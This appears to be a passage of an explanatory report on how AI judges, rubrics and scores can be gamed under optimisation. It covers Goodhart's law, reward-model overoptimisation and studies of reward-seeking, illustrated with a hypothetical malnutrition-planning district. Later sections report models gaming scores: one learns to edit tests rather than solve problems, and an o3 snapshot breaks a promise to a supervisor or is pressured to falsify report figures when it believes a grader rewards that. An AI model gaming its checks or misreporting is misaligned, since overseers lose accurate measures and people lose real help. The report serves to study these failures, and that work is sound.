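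The benchmark has 1,229 questions. More than three-quarters have a correct answer, and many of those come from existing exams. The rest ask for advice, such as how to allocate retirement savings. An AI judge plays an expert in the relevant dimension and applies a rubric of 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the advice is actionable. Judges for other dimensions also score an answer if they consider it relevant, so advice to discuss the savings with family members gets a score for relationships too. A response can earn at most 32.5 points. The rubric also subtracts penalties, including 100 points for promoting harmful behaviour, but the score can't go below zero.

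Each dimension's score is the geometric mean of three scores: those for the exam questions, the advice on that dimension, and the relevant advice from other dimensions. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores. Hilliard and colleagues tested 28 models, and OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 72 out of 100. None reached their target of 90, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

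Using a geometric mean instead of an arithmetic mean makes little difference here. The o3 model scored 43 on faith and between 66 and 88 on everything else. The arithmetic mean of its seven scores is 73, about one point above its published result.

The results for individual parts suggest a bigger problem with the judges. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, got 23% of the factual health questions right, about what guessing would achieve with four options, yet the judges gave its health advice 88 out of 100. o3 got 78% of the facts right and 92 for its advice. The more likely explanation seems to be that the rubric mostly rewarded a helpful manner, which even a weak model can produce, though small models may instead give better everyday advice than their exam results suggest.

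Gloo (2026) published results for 36 models in June 2026, and the leaders scored 83 to 84. One of them was GPT OSS 120B, whose score had risen since December. OpenAI released that model as a fixed copy that anyone can download, so it probably hadn't changed. Its answers on faith were warmer the second time, but the judges were also scoring differently. The faith judge marked 39% of the model's answers to other questions as relevant, up from 24%, and Gloo doesn't know why. Gloo had kept the same judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but it can't control how OpenAI updates them. When the judge is another company's model, scores can therefore change even if the scorer changes nothing.

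Gloo also scores the seven dimensions from a Christian point of view. Every model scored lower on that version, by 4 points for GPT-5 Mini and 19 for Claude Opus 4.5. Neither version is neutral, because someone had to decide what counts as good advice about faith or money.

### Good answers and better outcomes

HealthBench and the Flourishing AI Benchmark score what a model writes, not whether anyone recovers from an illness or saves for retirement. A high score is evidence about people's lives only if they receive the advice, follow it and benefit from it.

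These steps can fail even with trained users. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* cites a randomised trial that scored physicians' diagnostic reasoning with a rubric. Access to a language model did not improve the physicians' scores, although the model working alone outscored them by 16%. In the Penda trial in Nairobi, the tool improved treatment plans, but the researchers could not tell whether more patients recovered.

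The district's plan could likewise score 0.84 and never be used, or the staff could follow it exactly and find that the food it assigns to each clinic runs out in a week. The judge checks that the plan states an amount, but to check whether the amount is right, it would need the clinics' records and some idea of how many children will come.

### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

Training a model on a rubric score rewards whatever the judge will accept. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of the resulting improvement was real. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric.

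For each subject, the researchers trained one copy of the model against a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and another against a strong judge, GPT OSS 120B. A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the same answers with the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training. On answers from the original model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

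Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the judge credited now but not at the previous check. They then calculated what share of this new credit, by weight, all three panel members rejected. If a model gained credit on criteria with a total weight of 50, and all three members rejected criteria with a total weight of 20 among them, the share would be 40%.

| Share of new credit that the panel rejected | Weak judge | Strong judge |
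|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed at 15–21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed at 19–28% |

These shares are conservative, because they include only credit that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, the training score kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. Models two and four times the size showed the same pattern in medicine.

HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics, provided an outside check. The medical model trained against the weak judge peaked at 0.293 on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained against the strong judge was still improving at the end of training, when it scored 0.316.

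GPT-4o mini is a cheap judge with 83% agreement. Before the model was trained against it, it wrongly credited only about 10% of the medical criteria. But a model in training repeats whatever earns credit, so the judge's errors made up a growing share of what the model learned. An authority that tests its judge on ordinary plans will therefore underestimate how often the judge fails on plans from a system trained against it.

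### Three kinds of judging error

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each of 53,447 cases of rejected credit, and grouped the descriptions into three kinds of error. All three could easily occur with the district's rubric.

In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. The district's first criterion requires a list of the villages with the most malnourished children and an explanation of how food will reach them. A plan that lists the villages without explaining transport should get no credit, but a careless judge would award all 8 points.

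In another 35%, the judge credited the answer with something it didn't contain. For example, a judge might infer that a plan covers floods because it includes the line "staff will adapt to local conditions".

The remaining 29% were loose matches, where the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. For example, the fourth criterion requires a commitment to weigh a random sample of children. Plans to "monitor nutrition closely" or to count the sachets that clinics hand out are on the same topic, but neither involves weighing children.

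The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but both judges' errors fell in nearly the same proportions, which barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues think this suggests the errors come from the task of checking rubrics rather than from the weaknesses of a particular model. That is plausible, though two judges are a small sample to generalise from.

### A warning signal from the model's own probabilities

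Running three frontier models over every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper sign that training had stopped helping. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. Their signal, the *self-internalization gap*, uses these probabilities and needs no judge:

1. Show the model a question together with its rubric, and have it write ten answers.
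2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the model gives to those answers while it can see the rubric.
3. Calculate the same average for the same answers when the model sees only the question, and subtract the average from step 2.

If the average log-probability per token is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3. Each token is typically about 26% less probable without the rubric, since e^−0.3 is about 0.74. The gap moves towards zero as the model learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it.

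The gap followed the panel's score closely in all four runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, and its best point always came within 100 steps of the panel's. The judge's own score peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so it gave no sign that training should stop earlier. The gap is easy to compute and seems useful, but it can't show which criteria the judge is getting wrong, and using it means assuming that the rubric is sound.

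### When the judge applies an incomplete rubric

Better judging did not make the trained models better overall. The panel compared answers from the medical model trained against the strong judge with the original model's answers. Panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not.

The panel members also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without using the rubrics. The trained model gained 1.07 points on completeness but lost 0.85 on factual correctness, 1.10 on relevance and 2.91 on conciseness. Its overall quality rating fell by 1.02. The warning signal would not have revealed this, because the gap kept narrowing until the end of the strong-judge runs.

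The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. During training, the model went from meeting 28% of the criteria for including something to 42%, while its results on the second kind fell from 52% to 50%. Its answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. HealthBench's rubrics are better balanced but still put 76% of their weight on including things.

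It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than to list every way an answer can go wrong. The district's rubric has the same weakness, because it gives 20 of its 25 points for mentioning things. A plan that provides a tenth of the food the clinics need would still get full marks for stating how much they need.

Mahmoud and colleagues note that this explanation rests on correlations, because they did not retrain the model on rubrics with a different balance. They also ran each training set-up only once, and the panel consists of AI models that may share the judges' faults. On individual criteria, the panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another. But nobody asked experts to choose between the two models' answers without a rubric, which would be the more important comparison.

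### Rubrics that reward an invented number

A rubric can also be wrong, particularly if a language model wrote it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 169 questions that press for a conclusion the supplied documents can't support. One question asks for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, as a single percentage with no hedging. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence on hospital patients. An honest answer would explain that the documents don't support any percentage.

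Anthropic's Claude Sonnet wrote a 100-point rubric for this question. The rubric gave 30 points for a single percentage without hedging and another 20 for "0.0%", on the grounds that the probability must be zero if there were no trials. A confident answer of 0.0% scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

To see how common such rubrics are, Qin and colleagues had eleven models write rubrics. Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score as high as possible on it, and a smaller Claude model marked that answer alongside an honest one. Opus 5 also checked its own answer against a *certificate*, a list of claims the documents do and don't support. A rubric failed if an answer that violated the certificate scored at least as high as the honest one.

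On 150 of the questions, between 8% and 26% of each model's rubrics failed, compared with 36% to 98% on 45 especially difficult ones. Rubrics that followed the certificates never failed on those 45, so the questions could be marked fairly. When the rubric writers were told to reward faithful use of the evidence, failures on the difficult questions fell from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, although the drop for Opus 5 could be due to chance.

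This was a harsh test, because the attacker could read the rubric. A model in training normally can't, but training rewards answers that score higher, so the model can learn to exploit the rubric by trial and error. In the district, a donor might ask exactly how many percentage points a plan will cut from the malnutrition rate. If nobody has tried a similar plan, the honest response is to give a wide range or decline to estimate, and a rubric with points for "gives a precise estimate" would train the planner to make up a number.

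The failure rates are uncertain because they depend on which model does the checking. Qin and colleagues took one set of 45 rubrics, answers and marks, and changed only the model that checked answers against the certificates. The failure rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with a Gemini model and 76% with a GPT model.

### How far to trust an AI judge

Social scientists distinguish *reliability*, getting the same result each time, from *validity*, measuring what you intend to measure. A judge that always mistakes length for quality is reliable but not valid. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have mostly tested AI judges for reliability, and have adopted them faster than the evidence on validity justifies.

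The usual evidence that an AI judge is valid is that its ratings correlate with human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human ratings are often poor, because raters got vague instructions or no definition of what they were rating. One example is SummEval, a standard set of summaries that people rated from 1 to 5 for qualities such as fluency. Of three papers that tested AI judges on it, one gave the judge no definition of fluency, one made up its own, and one used the original but confused poor fluency with a speech disorder. The papers also used different rating scales. If a judge's ratings correlate with people's under those conditions, it is hard to tell what quality both sets of ratings reflect. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite research showing that AI judges often apply a criterion differently from how their instructions define it, and mix up separate qualities such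 as fluency and relevance.

Even simple agreement figures need care, because two judges will often agree by luck. Suppose each marks 70% of criteria as met, at random. They will agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them. A common correction is

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

With these numbers, observed agreement of 83% becomes (0.83 − 0.58)/0.42, or about 0.60, after correcting for chance. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or fairness, and 0.80 where a score decides whether a system goes into use. These cut-offs are partly conventional. Caban also examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. The papers were hand-picked, so the share across the field could differ.

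Better instructions can make an AI judge much more accurate. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare, describes a GPT-4o judge that rated medical answers from 0 to 3. At first, its ratings differed from the experts' by an average of 1.20 points, which is poor because always guessing 1.5 would never be off by more than 1.5. Adding examples from experts cut the error to 0.94, and adding scoring guidelines cut it to 0.62. The judge also flagged some mistakes that human reviewers had missed, such as an answer about asthma that included a drug that isn't for asthma.

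Instructions may not remove a preference for AI-written text. *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* compared clinicians' replies to patients with those from a system built on GPT-4. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 all favoured the AI's replies on completeness, correctness, clarity and empathy, while clinicians who graded the replies were less one-sided. Judges from other companies shared GPT-4's preference, so a model recognising its own work can't fully explain it. All of these models are now old, and the AI's replies may have been better in some respects. But a ministry that asks an AI judge to choose between an AI planner and its own staff should expect the judge to favour the AI.

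The judge for a remote district also needs local information that is not in the rubric. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* compared AI judges with human evaluators on health answers in Rwanda and attributes the gap between their scores mainly to the humans' knowledge of local medical practice. Combining several AI judges, with more weight on the better ones, brought the scores closer to the human ones, and the researchers think that adding national guidelines and local disease patterns to the instructions might narrow the gap further. If a plan for the district sent food trucks over a bridge that washed away last year, a nurse there would notice, but an AI judge would give the plan full marks for explaining how the food will arrive unless somebody had told it about the bridge.

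## Why a score stops tracking its goal under optimisation

If an AI judge hasn't been told that the bridge has washed away, it will overrate a few of every hundred plans that people write. If an AI system writes 100,000 plans and keeps the highest-scoring ones, plans that use the bridge will be much more common among those it keeps, because they look quicker and cheaper than plans that go round. This selection concentrates the judge's mistakes even though the judge is no less accurate than before.

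The economist Charles Goodhart described this pattern in 1975, when writing about British monetary policy. He observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People now call both *Goodhart's law*. Neither version explains why the collapse happens or how bad it gets. Some targets work tolerably well for years.

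### Four ways for the link to break

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, all of which could occur in the district.

*Regressional* Goodhart happens because choosing the highest score favours lucky measurement errors as well as good performance. If the health authority gives a prize to whichever of its 40 villages records the least malnutrition, the winner probably has good nurses, but its survey team probably also happened to visit healthier households than usual.

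*Extremal* Goodhart happens when a system pushes an indicator far outside the range in which people observed it. Suppose clinics that gave each treated child 90 sachets of therapeutic food had better results than clinics that gave 60. A planner scored on sachets per child might send 900, and most would be sold in the market. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same thing in language models. Early in training, high scores go with real quality, but strong optimisation leads the model towards kinds of answers that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and the evaluator's scores for those answers are a poor guide to quality.

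*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone changes the indicator in a way that doesn't advance the goal. When fewer children are malnourished, fewer are admitted to the feeding centre, so admissions are a reasonable indicator as long as nobody tries to change them directly. Closing the feeding centre would cut admissions to zero without reducing malnutrition.

*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when someone with different aims responds to the measure. If the authority pays a contractor for every child who recovers, the contractor can enrol healthy children as malnourished and discharge them as recovered a month later. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Gavi's payments per reported child created a similar temptation.

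The categories overlap. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use, and that regressional Goodhart doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is fair, because with purely regressional error the highest-scoring plan is still the best one to choose, even though it is worse than its score suggests.

### Picking the best of 1,000 plans

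Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Since true value and error vary equally, each accounts for half of that score on average, so the plan's true value is about 2.3.

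An authority that expected 4.6 would be disappointed, but choosing by score was still worthwhile. A plan picked at random would have been worth 0 on average, and even a perfect score would have found one worth only 3.24. More generally,

real share of the winner's score = variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

If the error's standard deviation were 3 instead of 1, the winner would score about 10.2, and only a tenth of that would be real.

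*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. Here the authority would halve every score, which would make its expectations realistic but leave the ranking, and so its choice, unchanged. The correction changes the choice only if some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose plan A scores 4 with an error variance of 3, and plan B scores 3 with an error variance of 1. The authority should expect 4 × 1/4 = 1 from plan A and 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 from plan B, so it should choose B.

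### When a few errors are enormous

Very large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve, but they are often more common in practice. Suppose that the score is exactly right for 999 plans in 1,000, and that a spreadsheet mistake adds a random amount between 100 and 1,000,000 to the score of the remaining one. The table compares this with the bell-curve case.

| Plans searched | Winner's score, normal error | Winner's true value, normal error | Winner's true value, rare huge errors |
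|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With 100 plans, the spreadsheet probably contains no slips, and the score works better than the one with normal errors. With 10,000 plans, it contains about ten slips, and the plan with the biggest one gets the highest score, so the authority has in effect picked a plan at random.

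A distribution has a *heavy tail* if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of selecting for high scores depends on whether the error in the score or the true value has the heavier tail. In one of their cases, the true value lies between 0 and 1, and the error follows a power law, which has a heavy tail. In that case, as selection gets stricter, the true value of the selected options rises, then falls back to what it would have been with no selection. If the true value has the heavier tail, the score becomes a better guide as selection gets stricter.

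A high correlation between score and goal offers little protection against heavy-tailed error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. With 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% takes a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normal instead, their formula implies that a score with a correlation of 0.99 stays informative until roughly the top one in 50 billion.

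In all of these cases, too much selection at worst yields a plan no better than a random one. The result can be worse than that only if the error depends on the true value. Suppose the huge slips affect only harmful plans, each with a true value of −2. The winner's average true value is then about −0.1 with 1,000 plans and −2 with 10,000. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that there is no limit to how bad the winner can be. In their worst case, the error averages zero and has the same modest variance at every level of true value, but its tail is heavier for worse options, so stricter selection picks worse and worse options.

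They also simulate a less contrived example, in which a program recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards what it has already shown them. The score uses the same formula as the true goal, except that it underestimates how quickly tastes shift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the score and the goal correlate at 0.8. The version with the highest score achieves 986 on the true goal, while the highest any version achieves on that goal is 56,539.

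Unlike in the theorems, neither the true gain nor the error can grow without limit in the district, because neither actual nor recorded malnutrition can fall below 0%. But comparing the tails is still useful in practice. A plan with a near-perfect score is more likely to have stopped anyone from recording malnutrition than to have ended it, because cutting malnutrition from 20% to zero in a year is close to impossible, whereas recording zero is easy. The error also probably depends on the true value, because a plan that turns the thinnest children away from clinics before the survey both does harm and improves the figures.

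### Goals that the score leaves out

A score can be accurate about what it measures and still omit something people care about. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analysed this problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, people value several features of the world that compete for limited resources, and the score counts only some of those features. A system that keeps raising the score first uses idle resources. Once those run out, it takes resources from the omitted features until those features are as low as they can go.

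Suppose the district spends $20,000 on therapeutic food and $40,000 on water, and has another $40,000 to spend. The true value of its spending is the natural logarithm of the food budget plus that of the water budget, both in thousands of dollars, but the score counts only food.

| Food | Water | True value |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $40,000 | 6.7 |
| $60,000 | $40,000 | 7.8 |
| $99,000 | $1,000 | 4.6 |
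| $99,990 | $10 | 0.0 |

The score rises with every row, and at first the true value rises too. An authority that stopped checking after the second row would conclude that the system worked. But as the last $10 leaves the water budget, the true value falls without limit. If the true value were a sum of square roots instead, it would start at 10.8, peak at 14.1 and never fall below 10.0, so maximising the score would leave the district only slightly worse off than before. The size of the loss depends on how bad it is to have none of what the score omits, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out the exact conditions under which the loss is unlimited.

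The assumption of a shared budget fits nearly every humanitarian programme, but the idea that the features only compete fits less well. Dirty water gives children diarrhoea, which makes them thin, so a planner scored on malnutrition has some reason to maintain the water pumps but much less reason to keep the schools open. Leaving something out of the score is therefore most dangerous when it does nothing for the indicators that are included.

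In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues asked whether any simplified score can be safe to optimise fully. They call a score *unhackable* if switching from one policy to another can never raise the score while lowering the true value. They proved that no real simplification is unhackable if a system can mix its actions in any proportion. In that case, a score is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does, or if either the score or the goal treats every policy as equally good.

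Suppose the true value for the district is the gain on malnutrition plus the gain on clean water, but the score counts only malnutrition. From almost any starting point, the system could raise the score while lowering the true value, by making a small shift that adds 0.01 to the malnutrition gain and takes 0.02 from the water gain.

This result depends on having a continuous range of policies. Suppose the authority instead offers the system three fixed plans, which raise both the malnutrition and water scores by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 respectively. The simplified score ranks these plans correctly. It fails again if someone adds a fourth plan that raises the malnutrition score by 0.31 and leaves the water score unchanged. Skalse and colleagues prove that for a finite list of policies, a safe simplified score always exists, but the authority may not be using one.

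The definition of an unhackable score is also very strict. A score counts as hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if both are terrible ones that no sensible system would choose, or the difference between them is trivial. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that a typical simplification does much harm.

Economists have studied the same problem in people. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed workers who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure well. Suppose a nurse in the district spends 20 hours a week treating malnourished children and 20 hours teaching parents how to prevent malnutrition. If the authority pays a bonus for each child treated, the nurse has a reason to stop teaching. Since the authority can't measure the teaching well enough to pay for it, a flat salary might be better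 than any bonus.

This fits a supplier's staff well, because they have limited hours and will usually do a decent job without a bonus for every task. Wang and Huang extended the analysis to AI agents in 2026, but some of the original reasoning doesn't necessarily apply to them. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, workers dislike effort and risk, and a flat salary works only if they are willing to do some useful work anyway. A planner trained from scratch on a score has no such willingness. A planner built on a language model may have something similar from its earlier training, in which case a weak incentive might preserve it better than a strong one.

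### How much a safe score would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much information about people's preferences a score needs before an extremely capable system can safely maximise it. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of the actions that produced them. The district's progress score is consequentialist because a rate of 14% earns 40% however the system achieved it.

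They define catastrophe by comparing the results of two useless systems. One knows nothing about the world or people's preferences, so a humanoid robot under its control would fall over. The other is highly capable but pursues an arbitrary goal, so it might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these two. In this model, the danger comes from competence, because an incompetent system can't do much damage.

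Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information in the score:

bits needed ≥ D / attainability

*D* is larger when safe outcomes are rarer. *Attainability* is the highest chance, across all outcomes, that a capable system could bring about a particular one if it tried. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the score has to identify a great many good ones.

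In the simplest version of the model, suppose one outcome in a million is safe, people want a safe result 90% of the time, and any given outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. *D* is then about 17.5 bits, so the score needs at least 17.5 billion bits. A cheap memory stick could hold that much information, but people would have to supply it. Answering "do you prefer A or B?" provides at most one bit, so an official would have to answer at least 17.5 billion such questions. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic cases to be much worse, with perhaps terabytes needed to describe a single outcome.

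The theorem assumes that the system knows exactly how the world works, that people fix the score in advance, and that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. The last assumption is hard to accept for a goal like reducing hunger, because anyone who knows that having 1,400 malnourished children is better than having 1,500 can infer that 1,450 falls in between.

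Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value. They argue that the bound stays large because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. That seems doubtful for broad groups of outcomes. "Fewer than 500 malnourished children, with everything else much as it is now" covers a vast number, and a very capable system could probably reach at least one of them. But it would be hard to specify "everything else much as it is now", which is the real concern behind the theorem.

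The paper also proves a more encouraging result, called *Goldilocks' Law*. For any number of available bits, there is some score of that size, and some level of optimisation pressure, at which a system does better on average than one with no information. The proof assumes only that some of the policies that look equally good in advance sometimes turn out better than others. A limited system can therefore gain from an imperfect score. But the theorem doesn't show how to find that level of pressure, or whether a particular score, such as the district's, is suitable.

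*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance at what point further optimisation will make a score stop tracking its goal. It adds that training never produces a system that maximises its score exactly, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and training stops early. Even a score that captured the goal perfectly would therefore leave a gap between what people intended and what the system does. The paper also calls the harmful kind of Goodhart's law the plausible default under strong optimisation. This claim is less secure, because El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems include cases where more selection keeps helping. Not knowing which case applies is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the worst case applies.

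The severity of the harm also matters. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that theorists usually compare a system with the best possible one, which makes a mildly disappointing result look like a failure. It proposes comparing the system with what would have happened without it, and with a world not shaped by human preferences. If malnutrition in the district would have stayed at 20%, a planner that wastes half its budget and reaches 17% has still helped, and one that lets the rate reach 21% has done harm. Neither result is close to a catastrophe, which would mean undoing much of what people have built, such as the wells, clinics and farms.

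### Measuring overoptimisation in language models

The classic experiment on optimisation pressure is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. Language-model developers often train a *reward model*, which predicts how much people will like an answer, and then train the language model to score well on it. To measure the damage from optimising too hard against a reward model, the researchers needed the true value of each answer. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used the scores of one large reward model, the "gold" model, instead. They trained smaller proxy models on those scores, optimised answers against a proxy, and then scored the answers with the gold model.

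The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. When the researchers generated *n* answers and kept the one the proxy liked best, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here *d*, the square root of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, measures how far the selection has moved from the model's ordinary answers. The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at *d* = α/β. With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain would peak when picking from about 1,400 answers and disappear at about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning produced a slightly different curve that also rose and fell. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, allowed more optimisation before the decline.

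These curves let researchers measure and partly predict the effects of Goodhart's law. But they describe old, weak models, and the gold model was itself a stand-in for people. Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to cover adversarial Goodhart, because their models couldn't deliberately manipulate a proxy. They warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could. In more recent rubric experiments, Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar divergence when the judge was weak.

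### Stumbling on a flaw or looking for one

A system can exploit a score without any awareness that the score exists. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) follows up an experiment in which simple learning agents earned rewards for satisfying simulated needs. The agents also had an easy action that reset those needs. They learned to keep using it and stopped solving their task, even though solving it would have earned more reward. They weren't deliberately pursuing reward, but had formed a habit that earned a reasonable amount of it.

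The follow-up tested whether a better-designed reward would prevent this. In an environment without the reset action, a search program tuned twelve parameters of the reward to serve the designer's goal. When the researchers made a free reset available, learning collapsed, and the agent did worse than one trained on the task alone. The district's authority could make the same mistake by testing a score against every trick it knew of, then using it where a new trick was possible.

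A more capable system might think about how people will score it. Researchers call this *reward-seeking*, and Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, complains that people often confuse it with reward hacking, or gaming. A simulated racing boat that spins in circles to collect points is gaming its score, but it has no concept of a score to seek. A programming model that refrains from cheating because it expects a grader to notice is seeking reward without gaming. In the district, the four combinations might look like this:

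| | Doesn't consider the score | Works out what will raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Games it | Neglects remote villages because such plans did well in training | Neglects remote villages because it infers that nobody surveys them |
| Doesn't game it | Serves remote villages to reach the children there | Serves remote villages because it expects an audit |

The two systems in the bottom row would produce the same plans and results, so ordinary testing could not distinguish them. They would behave differently only if the audits stopped.

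In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate such systems by changing what a model believes about its grader. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy does what it believes the grader wants, the model is reward-seeking. The documents need to give the two authorities opposite preferences because models that learned only one authority's preference tended to assume that the others shared it.

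The researchers applied this to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
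|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify figures in a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern. A health authority would worry about something very similar. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the late snapshot was also more inclined to follow the grader on trivial points of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. The gaps changed much less during training when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and EU law. This suggests that the model had become more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to anything it read.

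Models that have learned to game a score also seem to become more reward-seeking more generally. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. On one question of programming style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The fake documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

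All the evidence of growth during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to make their method reliable, and warn that a null result on a new model could be due to the method. The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can teach a model to side with its grader, but nobody yet knows how often it does.

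### Why such a trait would spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on a range of models. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest that diverse training is one such pressure. In that model, sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

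A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can earn a high reward either through a habit that works in only one environment or by working out what the grader rewards, which works in all of them. At the start, the habit is 10,000 times more common than the general strategy. Every 1,000 successful practice runs make a strategy ten times more common relative to everything else, and training allows 10,000 runs.

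With a single environment, both strategies get all 10,000 runs, and the habit stays more common. With ten environments, each environment has its own habit, which gets only 1,000 runs and becomes ten times more common. The general strategy still gets all 10,000 runs and becomes ten billion times more common, so it is then 100,000 times more common than any one habit.

Training a planner on varied simulated districts is a standard remedy for narrow shortcuts, because a trick that works in one district usually fails in the next. But if every district uses the same kind of score, learning how the score is calculated will help in all of them. Reducing malnutrition also raises the score in every district, but training will favour it only to the extent that it scores higher than gaming the calculation. Where the two score the same, the score does not favour a planner that feeds children who will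 never be weighed.

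## Methods that make a score harder to game

A planner that neglects children who won't be weighed is doing what its training rewarded. The health authority could rewrite the criteria so that neglect loses points, change how it combines the points, check some results independently, or optimise the planner less strongly for the score. Researchers have tried all four methods, mostly on small language models that answer questions.

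### Attacking a rubric before training starts

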